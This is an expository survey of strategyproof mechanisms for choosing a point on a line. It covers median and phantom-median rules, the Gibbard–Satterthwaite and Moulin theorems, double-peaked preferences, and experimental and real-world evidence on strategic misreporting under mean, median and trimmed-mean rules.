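# Strategyproof mechanisms on a line, and how far their results extend to higher dimensions and networks

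## What is strategic misreporting, and when is a rule strategyproof?

Groups often have to choose a single number or place, such as the temperature of an office, a tax rate, or the site of a library along a road. A common method is to ask everyone what they want and combine the answers by a fixed rule. Strategic misreporting means giving a false answer to pull the result towards what one really wants. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Economists study such rules in social choice theory, the theory of collective decisions, and computer scientists study them in algorithmic game theory.

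Suppose three people must choose one number between 0 and 100, and they want 30, 40 and 50. If they take the average and everyone answers honestly, the result is 40. But if the first person answers 0 instead of 30, the average becomes (0 + 40 + 50)/3 = 30, the number that person wanted. Similarly, if the other two answer honestly, the third person can raise the average to 50 by answering 80.

Now suppose the group takes the median, the middle one of the three answers. Honest answers again give 40. If the first person answers 0, the median is still 40. That person can only shift the result by answering above 40, which moves it further from 30. Similarly, the third person can only shift it by answering below 40, which moves it further from their own ideal. The second person already has their ideal result.

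Under averaging, one person's lie also tends to provoke others to lie. Suppose three people's true wishes are 10, 20 and 30, which average 20. The first two want to hold the number down and answer 0, while the third answers 90, so the average is 30, exactly what the third person wanted. These answers are in equilibrium because nobody can do better by changing their own answer alone. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, showed that strategic voting under a weighted average leads to a unique outcome, given by a median formula that combines the voters' true wishes with some parameters derived from their weights. A group that adopts averaging therefore still ends up with a kind of median, but reaches it through false answers.

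Laboratory evidence suggests that people misreport when a profitable lie is easy to find. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, had subjects divide a fixed budget among several projects. Under the mean rule, subjects made the extreme proposals that the equilibrium predicts when the equilibrium strategy was easy to identify. Results under a normalized median rule were more mixed. The experiment does not directly test the plain median on a line, because the normalized rule makes several medians add up to the budget and theory predicts only that voters will often be sincere under it.

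Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, list several harms of strategic misreporting in voting, though they acknowledge that some theorists see no reason for supporters of democracy to worry about it. An option that most people like can lose because everyone expects it to lose, and afterwards nobody can tell from the votes how popular it was. Well-informed voters get more out of their vote than others, and everyone spends effort working out how to vote that they could have spent on something else.

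### The basic definitions

Much of the literature describes these problems as placing a public building on a street. Most later work uses the version in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money* (Procaccia and Tennenholtz, 2013). There are n *agents*, the people or bodies whose wishes count. Agent i has a *peak* xᵢ, the point it likes best, which only that agent knows. The list of all the peaks, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), is the *profile*; in the first example it is (30, 40, 50). The group chooses a point y, the *facility*, which may be a library's location or a tax rate. An agent's cost is its distance from the facility, |y − xᵢ|, so a facility at 40 gives the agent at 30 a cost of 10.

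A *mechanism*, or rule, is a function f that maps the reported points to a facility location. A deterministic mechanism returns one point. For example, the median gives f(30, 40, 50) = 40. A randomized mechanism returns a lottery over points, and an agent's cost is its expected distance to the facility. If the rule picks one of the three agents at random and builds at that agent's reported point, the agent at 30 faces distances of 0, 10 and 20 with equal probability, so its expected cost is 10.

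Agent i has *single-peaked preferences* if outcomes get worse for the agent as they move away from its peak xᵢ in either direction. That is, the agent prefers a to b whenever xᵢ < a < b or b < a < xᵢ. An agent with a peak at 30 must prefer 35 to 45, and 25 to 10. The condition does not determine how the agent compares points on opposite sides of the peak, such as 20 and 35. The stronger assumption that an agent's cost is its distance from the outcome does determine this, and the agent prefers 35 because it is closer. The argument above for the median does not rely on that assumption.

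A deterministic mechanism is *strategyproof* if, for every profile x, every agent i and every false report x′ᵢ,

|f(x) − xᵢ| ≤ |f(x′ᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − xᵢ|,

where x₋ᵢ stands for the reports of everyone else. Averaging fails this test at (30, 40, 50): for the first agent the left side is 10, and with a false report of 0 the right side is 0. One such case is enough to disqualify a rule. Because the inequality must hold whatever the others report, an agent under a strategyproof rule has no need to guess what they will do.

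For lotteries, the same inequality applies to expected distances, so a lie may help in some draws as long as it does not help on average. Procaccia and Tennenholtz studied a rule that builds at the leftmost report with probability 1/4, at the rightmost with probability 1/4, and halfway between them with probability 1/2. At (30, 40, 50), the agent at 30 has an expected distance of 0/4 + 20/4 + 10/2 = 10. If it reports 20 instead, the halfway point moves closer to it, to 35, but the leftmost point moves away from it, to 20. The new expected distance is 10/4 + 20/4 + 5/2, which is again 10. Nguyễn, Perotin and Simon (2026), in *Strategic Facility Location in Euclidean Spaces*, contrast this requirement with a much more restrictive one, universal truthfulness, under which the lottery may only choose among deterministic rules that are each strategyproof. Building at the report of an agent drawn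 at random meets that condition. The rule with the halfway point does not, since an agent who knew that the halfway point would be used could gain by exaggerating.

*Group strategyproof* means that no coalition can misreport together so that all its members gain. Formally, for every coalition S and every joint misreport x′ₛ, there is some member i of S with |f(x) − xᵢ| ≤ |f(x′ₛ, x₋ₛ) − xᵢ|. The median is group strategyproof. To pull it below 40 in the first example, the agent at 40 or the agent at 50 would have to report less than 40, and either of them would lose by doing so. A stricter definition also forbids coalitions in which some members gain and the rest neither gain nor lose. Procaccia and Tennenholtz use the weaker definition because, they argue, an agent who gains nothing and cannot be paid has no reason to join.

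The remaining definitions measure how good an outcome is. The *total cost* of a facility, also called social cost, is the sum of all the distances, |y − x₁| + … + |y − xₙ|. The *maximum cost* is the largest of those distances, maxᵢ |y − xᵢ|. For peaks at 30, 40 and 50, a facility at 40 has a total cost of 20 and a maximum cost of 10; at 45 the figures are 25 and 15. With lotteries, both become expected values. The expected maximum cost is the average of the largest distance over the possible outcomes, so it can be higher than every agent's expected cost. For example, if one agent is at 30, another is at 50, and a coin flip decides which of the two points gets the facility, each agent has an expected cost of 10, but the expected maximum cost is 20 because one agent is always 20 away.

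Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems*, give the usual yardstick for comparing a mechanism with the best possible outcome. A mechanism has *approximation ratio* α if, on every profile,

cost of the mechanism's facility ≤ α × lowest possible cost.

When three agents have peaks at 30, 40 and 80, the median rule places the facility at 40, so the maximum cost is 40, the distance to the agent at 80. A facility at 55, halfway between the extremes, would reduce the maximum cost to 25, so the ratio is 40/25 = 1.6. If the middle agent's peak moves to 30, the ratio rises to 50/25 = 2, and no profile gives the median a higher ratio. This worst-case ratio may be far from the ratio on a typical profile. It also depends on treating distances as costs that one can add up and compare between people, which strategyproofness does not require.

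### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The median looks like an obvious solution, but rules of this kind are rare once the options no longer lie on a line. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, confirmed a conjecture that strategic voting is possible under every significant voting system in which chance plays no role. Mark Satterthwaite published a proof of his own in 1975. In the form that Conitzer and Walsh give, the theorem concerns deterministic rules that choose one winner from three or more alternatives, with voters free to rank the alternatives in any order. Every such rule has at least one of these defects:

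- one fixed voter always gets their favourite (the rule is dictatorial);
- some alternative can never win, whatever the votes;
- some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting.

Under ordinary plurality voting, a voter can gain by misreporting. Conitzer and Walsh describe an election among a, b and c in which the first voter votes for a, the second votes for b, and ties go to the alternative that comes first in the alphabet. The third voter ranks c first, b second and a last. If this voter honestly votes for c, all three alternatives tie and a wins. If the voter votes for b instead, b wins, which the voter prefers to a.

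Allowing rules to use lotteries helps little. Conitzer and Walsh also report a later theorem by Gibbard (1977) that, with unrestricted preferences, every strategyproof randomized rule is a lottery over rules that each either depend on at most one vote or allow at most two alternatives to win.

The theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order, but single-peaked preferences on a line rule out some orders. Suppose a town can spend 30, 40 or 50 million on a river crossing. Of the six possible rankings, single-peakedness excludes the two that put 40 last. Without this restriction, a resident might most want to spend 30 million on repairs, accept 50 million for a new bridge, and consider 40 million a waste. If the other two residents report 40 and 50, an honest report of 30 gives a median of 40, this resident's worst outcome, while a false report of 50 gives 50. The median is therefore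 open to manipulation once such preferences are possible, as the theorem requires.

To avoid the impossibility theorem, we therefore have to give up one of its assumptions, which is how Moulin (1980) presented his work on the line in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*. He limited agents to single-peaked preferences, had them report only their peaks, and found a family of strategyproof rules, all variants of the median. A milder restriction may not be enough, because Procaccia and Tennenholtz cite a version of the theorem, by Barberà and Peleg, that applies to continuous preferences.

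Conitzer and Walsh observe that an organizer cannot make voters' preferences single-peaked, and that discarding ballots that are not single-peaked only forces those voters to misreport. The median's strategyproofness therefore depends on the agents' preferences actually being single-peaked for the decision at hand.

### Honesty without payments

Payments are another standard remedy for misreporting. The facility should be halfway between the two extreme peaks if the aim is to minimize the greatest distance from any agent to the facility, but agents can then gain by exaggerating. With peaks at 30, 40 and 50, the agent at 50 can report 70 and move the facility from 40 to 50. Procaccia and Tennenholtz note that this incentive disappears if each agent pays the distance between the chosen location and the one the rule would have chosen without that agent. Without the agent at 50, the facility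 would be at 35. If this agent is honest, its distance is 10 and its payment is 5, for a total of 15. If it reports 70, its distance falls to 0 but its payment rises to 15, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

In many settings, though, nobody can charge such a payment. A council choosing a site for a clinic, for example, is very unlikely to bill the residents whose answers changed the location. Schummer and Vohra (2007), in *Mechanism Design without Money*, give the examples of political decisions, which often must be made without payments, and organ donation, where patients and their relatives may arrange exchanges but the law forbids cash compensation. Nguyễn and colleagues add medical care and public services more generally.

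Procaccia and Tennenholtz proposed a different approach, which they called approximate mechanism design without money. The designer accepts a somewhat worse outcome than the best one in return for honest reports, and measures the loss by the approximation ratio. Procaccia and Tennenholtz expected economists and computer scientists to find different parts of this idea unfamiliar. Economists had long designed rules without payments, but they judged outcomes by yes-or-no properties such as Pareto efficiency (no alternative helps one agent and harms none), which don't show how much a rule loses. Computer scientists routinely measured losses but assumed that payments were possible. They also used approximation mostly because finding the best outcome would take a computer too long, as in auctions where people bid on bundles of goods.

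The best locations on a line are easy to compute, so computational difficulty is no reason to approximate here. Finding the median requires only sorting the reports, and finding the halfway point requires only the two extremes. Even with two facilities, a planner who knew the true peaks could sort them, try each of the n − 1 ways to cut the list in two, and build at the median of each part in the best split. *Anchoring for Truthfulness* (Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) makes the same point for any number of facilities on a line, where the computation is tractable and only the agents' incentives call for approximation. It interprets the approximation ratio as a measure of what is lost by getting honest reports without payments. With one facility and total cost as the measure, nothing is lost. Moving the facility away from the median takes it further from at least half of the agents and brings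 it closer to at most half, so the median is already the best choice. With maximum cost as the measure, the best choice is the halfway point, which agents can manipulate, so any strategyproof rule must sometimes produce a higher maximum cost than the best choice would.

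## Which real decisions lie on a line, and how well does the model fit them?

The same few examples recur throughout the literature. *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Euclidean and Manhattan Space* (Walsh, 2021) lists distribution centres along a motorway, sewage plants along a river, tax rates and room temperatures. *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* (Walsh, 2025) adds the deadline for a project. The table describes each example in the model's terms. Its last column gives a lie that could benefit the person telling it if the group averaged the reports.

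| Decision | Agent | Peak | Facility | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution centre on a motorway | A shop that the centre will supply | The shop's own junction | The centre's site | A shop at km 60 claims to be at km 90 |
| Treatment plant on a river | A town that must pipe its sewage to the plant | The point where its main sewer meets the river | The plant's site | An upstream town names a point further upstream |
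| Thermostat | A person in the office | The temperature that person finds most comfortable | The setting | Someone who wants 23 °C asks for 26 °C |
| Tax rate | A voter | The rate the voter thinks best | The rate adopted | A voter who wants 20% asks for 0% |
| Project deadline | A member of the team | The date that member would choose | The date set | Someone who needs until June asks for September |

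To treat these decisions as facility location on a line, we have to assume that:

- a single number describes each option;
- each agent has one peak, and outcomes get worse on both sides of it;
- an agent's cost equals its distance from the facility;
- only the agent knows its peak;
- nobody can pay or charge anybody else.

The median is strategyproof as long as the first two assumptions hold. The distance assumption matters only when we add up costs to measure how good an outcome is. The last two assumptions explain why a group would need a strategyproof rule. If the planner already knew the peaks, or could charge people for their influence, there would be other ways to reach a good outcome.

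### Testing the assumptions

A line fits the choice of a thermostat setting, because a single number describes each option. It fits income tax less well. Procaccia and Tennenholtz place voters on a scale of national income tax rates from 50% on the extreme left to 0% on the extreme right, but a real income tax also has bands, thresholds and allowances. Two voters may agree on the top rate but disagree about the income at which it should start, and then neither voter's ideal schedule is to the left of the other's. The line therefore describes a vote on one rate with everything else fixed. Locations along a river with tributaries form a tree instead of a line. Deadlines fit on a line, but times of day form a circle because 23:00 is close to 01:00.

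Whether preferences are single-peaked can depend on who the agents are. Towns that pay for pipes want the treatment plant close, but people who live by the river may want it as far away as possible, so their own address is the worst site. If three such residents live at km 2, 5 and 9 and the planner builds at the median reported address, the resident at km 5 gains by claiming to live at km 9.

People's dissatisfaction with an outcome is rarely equal to its distance from their ideal. Suppose three colleagues want 19, 20 and 23 °C, and a degree too cold bothers each of them three times as much as a degree too warm. At the median of 20, the total discomfort is 1 + 0 + 9 = 10. At 23, it is 4 + 3 + 0 = 7. The median is still strategyproof, since each person's discomfort grows as the temperature moves away from their ideal in either direction, but it no longer minimizes total discomfort. The river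 has the same asymmetry because sewage flows downhill and a plant upstream of a town needs pumps. On the motorway, a chain may own several shops and care about its distance to all of them. Procaccia and Tennenholtz treat agents with several locations as a separate case, in which choosing the location with the lowest total distance is no longer strategyproof.

The motorway example fits the model least well in its assumption of private information. A company that plans a depot can look up its customers' addresses, so a shop at km 60 can hardly claim to be at km 90. Cole and Jangir (2025), in *Facility Location with Public Locations and Private Doubly-Peaked Costs*, make this objection about schools and fire stations. Planners presumably know where the residents live, but not how near each resident wants the building to be. The ban on payments also looks odd for a depot, because firms that share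 one can sign a contract under which some compensate others. The ban is much more natural among colleagues or voters.

Of the five examples, the thermostat seems to fit best. It has one dial, people's comfort is hard to verify, and few offices would charge staff for their influence on it. A deadline fits nearly as well, though a manager can often estimate how long the work will take, and someone away for two weeks may prefer a date before or after the trip to one during it.

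### Facilities that people want near, but not next door

A person with two peaks prefers either of two separate outcomes to anything between them. *Facility Location with Double-peaked Preferences* (Filos-Ratsikas, Li and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a primary school on a street. Parents want a school that their children can walk to, but not the noise and parking trouble of one next door. They might like it best five minutes away in either direction.

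Such preferences also occur in politics. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues cite Patrick Egan's work on American surveys from 1964 to 1970 about the Vietnam War. A considerable share of respondents ranked the middle option, staying in Vietnam while trying to end the war, below both pulling out and taking a stronger stand. Cole and Jangir mention parents whose preferences over the state school budget, a single number, are not single-peaked. These parents would accept high spending, because they would then use the state schools, or low spending, which would leave them money for private ones, but they dislike anything in between.

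Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues assume that every agent wants the facility at the same distance b from home. With a facility at y, the cost to an agent who lives at xᵢ is

c + | |y − xᵢ| − b |,

where c is a cost that the agent bears even when the facility is at one of its peaks. Here the private information is the agent's home, and the two peaks are xᵢ − b and xᵢ + b.

The median is not strategyproof under these preferences. Suppose three families live at 0, 4 and 12 minutes along a street and each wants the school five minutes away. The median address is 4, so honest reports would put the school at the middle family's home. If that family claims to live at 9, the median moves to 9, exactly five minutes from its real home. Building the school five minutes to the right of the median doesn't solve the problem. Honest reports would then put the school at 9, but the family at 12 wants it at 7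 or 17. By claiming to live at 2, this family lowers the median to 2 and gets the school at 7.

A coin flip removes the incentive to lie. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proposed building at the median minus b or the median plus b, each with probability 1/2. In the example, the school goes to −1 or 9. The family at 12 is 8 or 2 minutes from its nearer peak, an average of 5. If it claims to live at 2, the possible sites become −3 and 7, which are 10 and 0 minutes from that peak, and the average is still 5. Any gain from lying under one outcome of the flip comes with at least as large a loss under the other.

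This lottery has an approximation ratio of 1 + b/c for total cost and either 1 + b/c or 2, whichever is larger, for maximum cost. If c represents the walk to the school, so that c = b, both ratios are 2. With single-peaked preferences, the median minimizes total cost without a lottery. Coalitions are also harder to handle here than with single-peaked preferences. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that no deterministic rule can treat all agents alike, move the facility by t whenever all reports move by t, and be group strategyproof in the stricter sense defined earlier.

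In Cole and Jangir's model, the planner knows every resident's address but relies on residents to report their preferred distances, which are at most B. The planner can ignore these reports and build at the median address, so residents gain nothing by lying. The total cost is then at most nB above that of the best site, where n is the number of residents. Cole and Jangir also found a strategyproof rule that is never worse than this and sometimes much better. But they proved that, even with public addresses, every deterministic strategyproof rule must sometimes exceed the lowest total cost by at least nB/24. If B is 480 metres, the worst-case average excess per resident is at least 20 metres under any such rule and at most 480 metres under the median rule. The best guarantee a deterministic strategyproof rule can give lies somewhere in this wide range.

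### What a bounded range changes

Most of the examples have natural limits. Walsh (2025) notes that a boiler limits a thermostat's range and that a treatment plant has to be on the river, and therefore confines agents and facilities to a finite interval [a, b].

When a group averages its members' requests, limits on those requests restrict how far one person can shift the result by lying. Suppose a thermostat runs from 16 to 26 °C, and five colleagues want 19, 20, 21, 22 and 24. The average is 21.2. The other four requests sum to 82, so the colleague who wants 24 would have to ask for 5 × 24 − 82 = 38 °C to raise the average to 24. Asking for the maximum of 26 raises it only to 21.6. In general, if requests must lie between a and b, one of n agents can shift the average by at most (b − a)/n, so a lie has less effect in a large group.

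If agents could report any number, averaging would lead to endless escalation. Any agent could move the average exactly to its own peak, whatever the others reported, so if two agents had different peaks, at least one would always want to change its report. Limits on the scale stop the escalation when people reach its ends. The median is strategyproof with or without limits.

A bounded range also lets us express satisfaction on a common scale. Walsh defines the utility of agent i on the interval [0, 1] as uᵢ = 1 − |y − xᵢ|, and for other intervals [a, b] divides the distance by b − a. At a setting of 21 °C, the colleague who wants 24 has a utility of 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Everyone's utility lies between 0 and 1, so we can apply standard measures of inequality such as the Gini index.

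However, a rule can be acceptable when measured by distance but terrible when measured by utility. If two colleagues want 16 and 26 and the rule picks 16, the largest distance is 10 degrees, twice the lowest possible value of 5. The lowest utility is 0 when it could have been 0.5, so the ratio of the best achievable to the actual value is infinite. One remedy is to use the midpoint of the range, which does not depend on anyone's report. Walsh analyses a strategyproof rule that picks the midpoint if there are reports on both sides of it, and otherwise picks the report nearest to it. Under this rule, nobody is more than half the range from their peak, and the lowest utility is at least two-thirds of the best achievable.

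### Do people actually misreport?

Laboratory experiments can show whether people vote sincerely, because the experimenter assigns the peaks and therefore knows who is lying. In *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, Marchese and Montefiori (2011) had participants choose the quantity of a public good by averaging their votes, and tested whether they voted for the quantity they wanted. Puppe and Rollmann regard the extreme votes in their own experiment as consistent with that study.

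*A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible* (De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that closely matches the model. In each session, 21 students received positions between 0 and 20 and voted for a number in the same range. The outcome was the average vote, and each student earned 20 points minus the outcome's distance from their position. The 168 students each voted 25 times. In half of the sessions, the students knew that every position from 0 to 20 belonged to exactly one person. Theory predicts that everyone below 10 votes 0 and everyone above 10 votes 20.

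In those sessions, 44.4% of the votes were at the predicted extreme and only 8.9% were honest. These figures leave out students at 0, 10 and 20, for whom the honest vote and the best vote are the same. Students near the ends of the scale voted for the extreme 58% of the time, and those near the centre 23%. Students also learned to vote for the extreme. Only about a quarter of the votes were extreme in the first five rounds, when nobody saw the results, and the share rose once students could see the outcome of each round.

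A further 84 students played the same game with the median in place of the average. The share of honest votes rose significantly, to 19.6%, but about four in five votes were still false even though voting honestly was the best strategy. Unlike the students who played with the average, these students did not get better with practice.

A likely reason is that most lies under the median rule don't change the outcome. If the median is 10, a student whose peak is 4 gets the same result by voting 0, 4 or 9, so experience gives the student no reason to prefer 4. Puppe and Rollmann found the same pattern in their budget experiment, which had 120 students in groups of five. Under the normalized median rule, 19% of votes were honest, compared with 6% under averaging. But about 60% of votes under the median rule would have been best responses if everyone else had voted honestly, so many of the lies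 left the liar no worse off. When students knew each other's peaks, those whose peak would decide the outcome voted honestly 42% of the time, compared with 19% for the others.

Harmless lies can't fully explain the results of the experiment by De Sinopoli and colleagues. Honest votes would have produced a median of exactly 10 in every round. The actual median kept moving, whereas the average came close to 10 by the end of each phase. Exaggerating on one's own side of 10 leaves the median at 10, so some students must have cast votes that could hurt them. Strategyproofness guarantees that honesty is a best choice, but many of these students apparently did not recognize this.

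### Medians and trimmed means in real institutions

Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, remark that real decisions rarely follow the median rule. From 1954, the consortium of oil companies in Iran used a rule close to this to set the country's total output, as John Blair described in *The Control of Oil* (1976). Each company named a level, and the consortium adopted the highest level that companies with at least 70% of the shares had matched or exceeded. If companies with 40%, 35% and 25% of the shares name 100, 80 and 60, the result is 80. The first company can't raise it by asking for more, and the third can't lower it by asking for less. Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, used the plain median for a real decision in a field experiment, where students in Karlsruhe divided money between a bike shop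 and a campus garden under either the median or the mean.

Trimmed means are much more common. A trimmed mean discards some of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. The median is the extreme case, which keeps only the middle report. *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) mentions figure skating, where the highest and lowest scores do not count, and the interest-rate benchmark LIBOR, whose calculation discarded the top and bottom quarters of the banks' submissions. The International Organization of Securities Commissions recommended trimming in 2013 because, in its view, trimming reduces the incentive to manipulate.

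Dropping the highest and lowest scores reduces a judge's incentive to exaggerate but does not remove it. Suppose five judges give a skier 86, 86, 87, 88 and 88, and the sixth thinks the run deserves 87. If the sixth judge gives 87, the plain average and the trimmed average are both 87. If the sixth judge gives 95 instead, the plain average rises to 88.33, while the trimmed average rises only to 87.25, because the 95 is dropped and the second 88 now counts.

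Louis and colleagues showed that even this small incentive can be enough to produce extreme votes in equilibrium. Suppose five people want 10, 20, 25, 60 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. Under averaging, the first three vote 0, the other two vote 100, and the result is 40. If the highest and lowest votes do not count, nobody has a reason to vote differently, and the result is (0 + 0 + 100)/3 = 33.3. The median gives 25. In laboratory groups of five, Louis and colleagues found that trimming one vote at each end made people only slightly more honest, and most of the improvement came with the median. In the published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation*, Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris (2023) again conclude that people keep voting for extremes except at the most extreme levels of trimming.

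Professional judges seem to react more strongly. Krumer and colleagues studied 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe, where skiers perform tricks in a channel of snow. Until the 2018/19 season, the result was the average of five judges' scores. The ski federation then used six or seven judges and dropped the highest and lowest scores. Before the change, judges gave skiers from their own country 0.43 points more than the rest of the panel did in men's events and 0.58 more in women's. Afterwards they gave them 0.10 points less than the rest of the panel in men's events and 0.21 more in women's, and the remaining favouritism was mostly statistically insignificant.

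Trimming may not be the only cause. The panels also became larger, and from 2019/20 an automatic alert flagged large gaps between the judges' scores. Krumer and colleagues suggest that reputation may play a part, since judges who want to appear unbiased will want their scores to count, and the published results mark the scores that didn't count. Students in a laboratory don't have this concern because they vote anonymously for money.

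Judging also differs from the thermostat in what counts as an honest report. A judge who wants a compatriot to win may have a peak of 100, whatever the quality of the run. Under the median, this judge can report 100 and be honest in the model's sense, because a strategyproof rule only removes the reason to misstate what one wants. To learn how good the run was, the federation needs judges who care about getting the score right.

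## Which strategyproof rules exist on a line?

The economist Duncan Black came to single-peaked preferences by studying majority voting. In 1948 he argued that many groups choose a single quantity, or a candidate on a left–right scale, and asked what happens when they compare the options two at a time. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, credits Black with two results for an odd number of agents: the median peak beats every other option in a majority vote, and nobody can gain by misreporting when the group chooses the median peak.

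The majority result follows from counting peaks. Suppose there are n = 2k + 1 agents and m is the median peak. At least k + 1 agents have their peak at or to the right of m. If a rival option y is to the left of m, these agents all prefer m, because y is further from their peak on the same side. They form a majority, so m beats y. The same argument works for a rival to the right of m.

The count also completes the earlier argument that the median minimizes total cost. If the facility moves left from m by a distance d, the cost rises by exactly d for at least k + 1 agents and falls by at most d for each of the others, so the total rises by at least (k + 1)d − kd = d. If there are n = 2k agents, every point between the two middle peaks minimizes total cost, and Procaccia and Tennenholtz use the left peak as the median.

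### Order statistics

The kth order statistic is the kth smallest report. The leftmost report is the first order statistic, and the median of five reports is the third. For any fixed k, the rule that picks the kth smallest report is group strategyproof.

To see why, suppose the facility is at m when everyone reports honestly, and a coalition's false reports move it left to y. At least k reports are now at y or to its left. But at most k − 1 true peaks lie to the left of m, so some coalition member whose peak is at m or to its right has reported a point to the left of m. This member is worse off, because the facility has moved further from their peak on the same side. Similarly, if the facility moves right, at least n − k + 1 reports lie to the right of m but at most n − k true peaks do, so some coalition member whose peak is at m or to its left is worse off.

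A coalition therefore can't change the outcome without making one of its members worse off, so order statistics also satisfy the stricter definition of group strategyproofness.

Order statistics other than the median are useful when an error in one direction is worse than an error in the other. For the three colleagues who mind a degree too cold three times as much as a degree too warm, total discomfort was lower at the highest request than at the median. Always adopting the highest request is also strategyproof. In a larger office with the same asymmetry, the best setting is the lowest request that is at least as high as three-quarters of all requests. The office has to know how much more people mind a degree too cold than a degree too warm, and the calculation assumes that this ratio is the same for everyone.

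### Moulin's theorem

We can get many more strategyproof rules by adding fixed points to the reports before taking the median. These points are called phantoms because, as Weymark explains, Kim Border and James Jordan interpreted them in 1983 as the peaks of "phantom" voters. Moulin's theorem of 1980 concerns rules that use only the reported peaks. Such a rule for n agents is anonymous, Pareto efficient and strategyproof if and only if there are n − 1 phantoms p₁ ≤ … ≤ pₙ₋₁ such that, for every profile,

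f(x) = median(x₁, …, xₙ, p₁, …, pₙ₋₁).

The phantoms can be anywhere on the scale, including its ends, but they must not depend on the reports. The formula takes the median of 2n − 1 numbers, and because 2n − 1 is odd, there is always a single middle number.

All these rules have the three properties. A phantom is equivalent to an agent who always gives the same report. No coalition among 2n − 1 agents can profitably manipulate the median, so no coalition of the n real agents can. The rules are anonymous because the order of the reports doesn't matter. Pareto efficiency on a line means that the facility always lies within the range of the peaks, and n − 1 phantoms are too few to push the median past all n reports.

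If we drop Pareto efficiency, the theorem allows n + 1 phantoms. The outcome can then be completely independent of the agents' reports. If all n + 1 phantoms are at the same point, they outnumber the n reports, so the median is always that point.

With three agents on the interval [0, 1], there are two phantoms, and the rule picks the third smallest of the five numbers. The table gives the outcome for three profiles.

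| Phantoms | Peaks 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 | Peaks 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | Peaks 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Leftmost agent |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Midpoint or nearest agent |
| 0 and 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Median |

When both phantoms are at 0, they take the first two places in the order, so the third smallest number is the leftmost report. When one is at 0 and the other at 1, they take the first and last places, so the third smallest number is the ordinary median of the reports.

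When both phantoms are at 1/2, the outcome is 1/2 if the three agents are on both sides of it, because one or two reports then lie below 1/2 and a phantom is in third place. If all three reports are above 1/2, the phantoms come first and the lowest report is third, and if all three are below, the highest report is third, so in both cases the outcome is the report nearest to 1/2. Walsh gives the corresponding phantoms for any number of agents. In general, placing n − k phantoms at the left end and k − 1 at the right end selects the kth smallest report.

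A designer can choose the phantoms by deciding what the outcome should be when agents are split between the two extremes, 0 and 1. If k agents report 1 and the other n − k report 0, the median is the kth smallest phantom, pₖ. With three agents, p₁ is the outcome when one agent reports 1 and two report 0, and p₂ is the outcome when two report 1 and one reports 0. The outcomes in these extreme cases determine the outcome in every other case.

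For instance, the designer might want the outcome to be proportional, so that if a third of the agents report 1 and the rest report 0, the facility goes to 1/3. The phantoms must then be at 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* derives this evenly spaced rule from proportionality (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021).

The same rule also gives the result that strategic voters reach under averaging. In the earlier example with true wishes of 10, 20 and 30, that result was 30. On a scale from 0 to 100, the phantoms are at 33.3 and 66.7, and honest answers give the median of 10, 20, 30, 33.3 and 66.7, which is also 30. A group that wants the equilibrium result of averaging can therefore get it with honest answers.

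### Rules that are not anonymous

Some groups want to give certain members more influence. Moulin also found the general formula for this case. It has a threshold a_S for every coalition S, including the empty one, and a larger coalition never has a lower threshold than a smaller one inside it. The outcome is

f(x) = max over all S of min{a_S, xᵢ for every i in S}.

If all members of S report a_S or more, the outcome is at least a_S, whatever the others report. The threshold a_S is therefore how far right S can push the outcome on its own. Moulin's version takes the minimum of maxima instead, and Weymark notes that the two forms are equivalent.

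Suppose two agents choose a point in [0, 1], and the thresholds are 0 for the empty coalition, 0.7 for the first agent alone, 0.3 for the second alone, and 1 for both together. If the first reports 0.9 and the second 0.1, the outcome is max{0, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1} = 0.7. If they swap reports, the outcome is max{0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1} = 0.3. The first agent has more influence, so the outcome is closer to that agent's report in both cases.

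The Iranian oil consortium's rule also has this form. A coalition's threshold is the highest possible output if its members hold at least 70% of the shares, and the lowest possible output otherwise. In the earlier example with three companies, the only coalitions that reach 70% are the two largest companies together and all three together, so the formula gives the lower of the two largest companies' requests. The smallest company's request has no effect on the outcome.

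The formula is strategyproof because no agent can bring the outcome closer to their peak by misreporting it. If an agent's peak is to the right of the outcome, every term that includes the agent is at most equal to the outcome, so something other than the agent's report limits each of these terms. A higher report therefore changes nothing, and a lower one can only move the outcome further left. If the agent's peak is to the left of the outcome, the term that determines the outcome doesn't include the agent, so a lower report has no effect and a higher one can only move the outcome further right.

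Under this formula, agent j is a dictator if every coalition that includes j has a threshold at the right end of the scale and every other coalition has one at the left end. If a coalition's threshold depends only on its size, the rule is anonymous and the thresholds are the phantoms. With ten agents, an anonymous and Pareto efficient rule needs nine phantoms, whereas the general formula has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 thresholds. Weymark proved that the general rule is Pareto efficient exactly when the threshold is at the left end for the empty coalition and at the right end for the whole group.

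### Why there are no others

The harder half of Moulin's theorem is that every strategyproof rule of the kind it describes has this form. One way to prove it uses an agent's *option set*, which is the set of outcomes the agent can reach by varying its own report once the others have reported. According to Weymark, several economists introduced this idea in the early 1980s, and a 1990 article by Barberà and Peleg made it popular.

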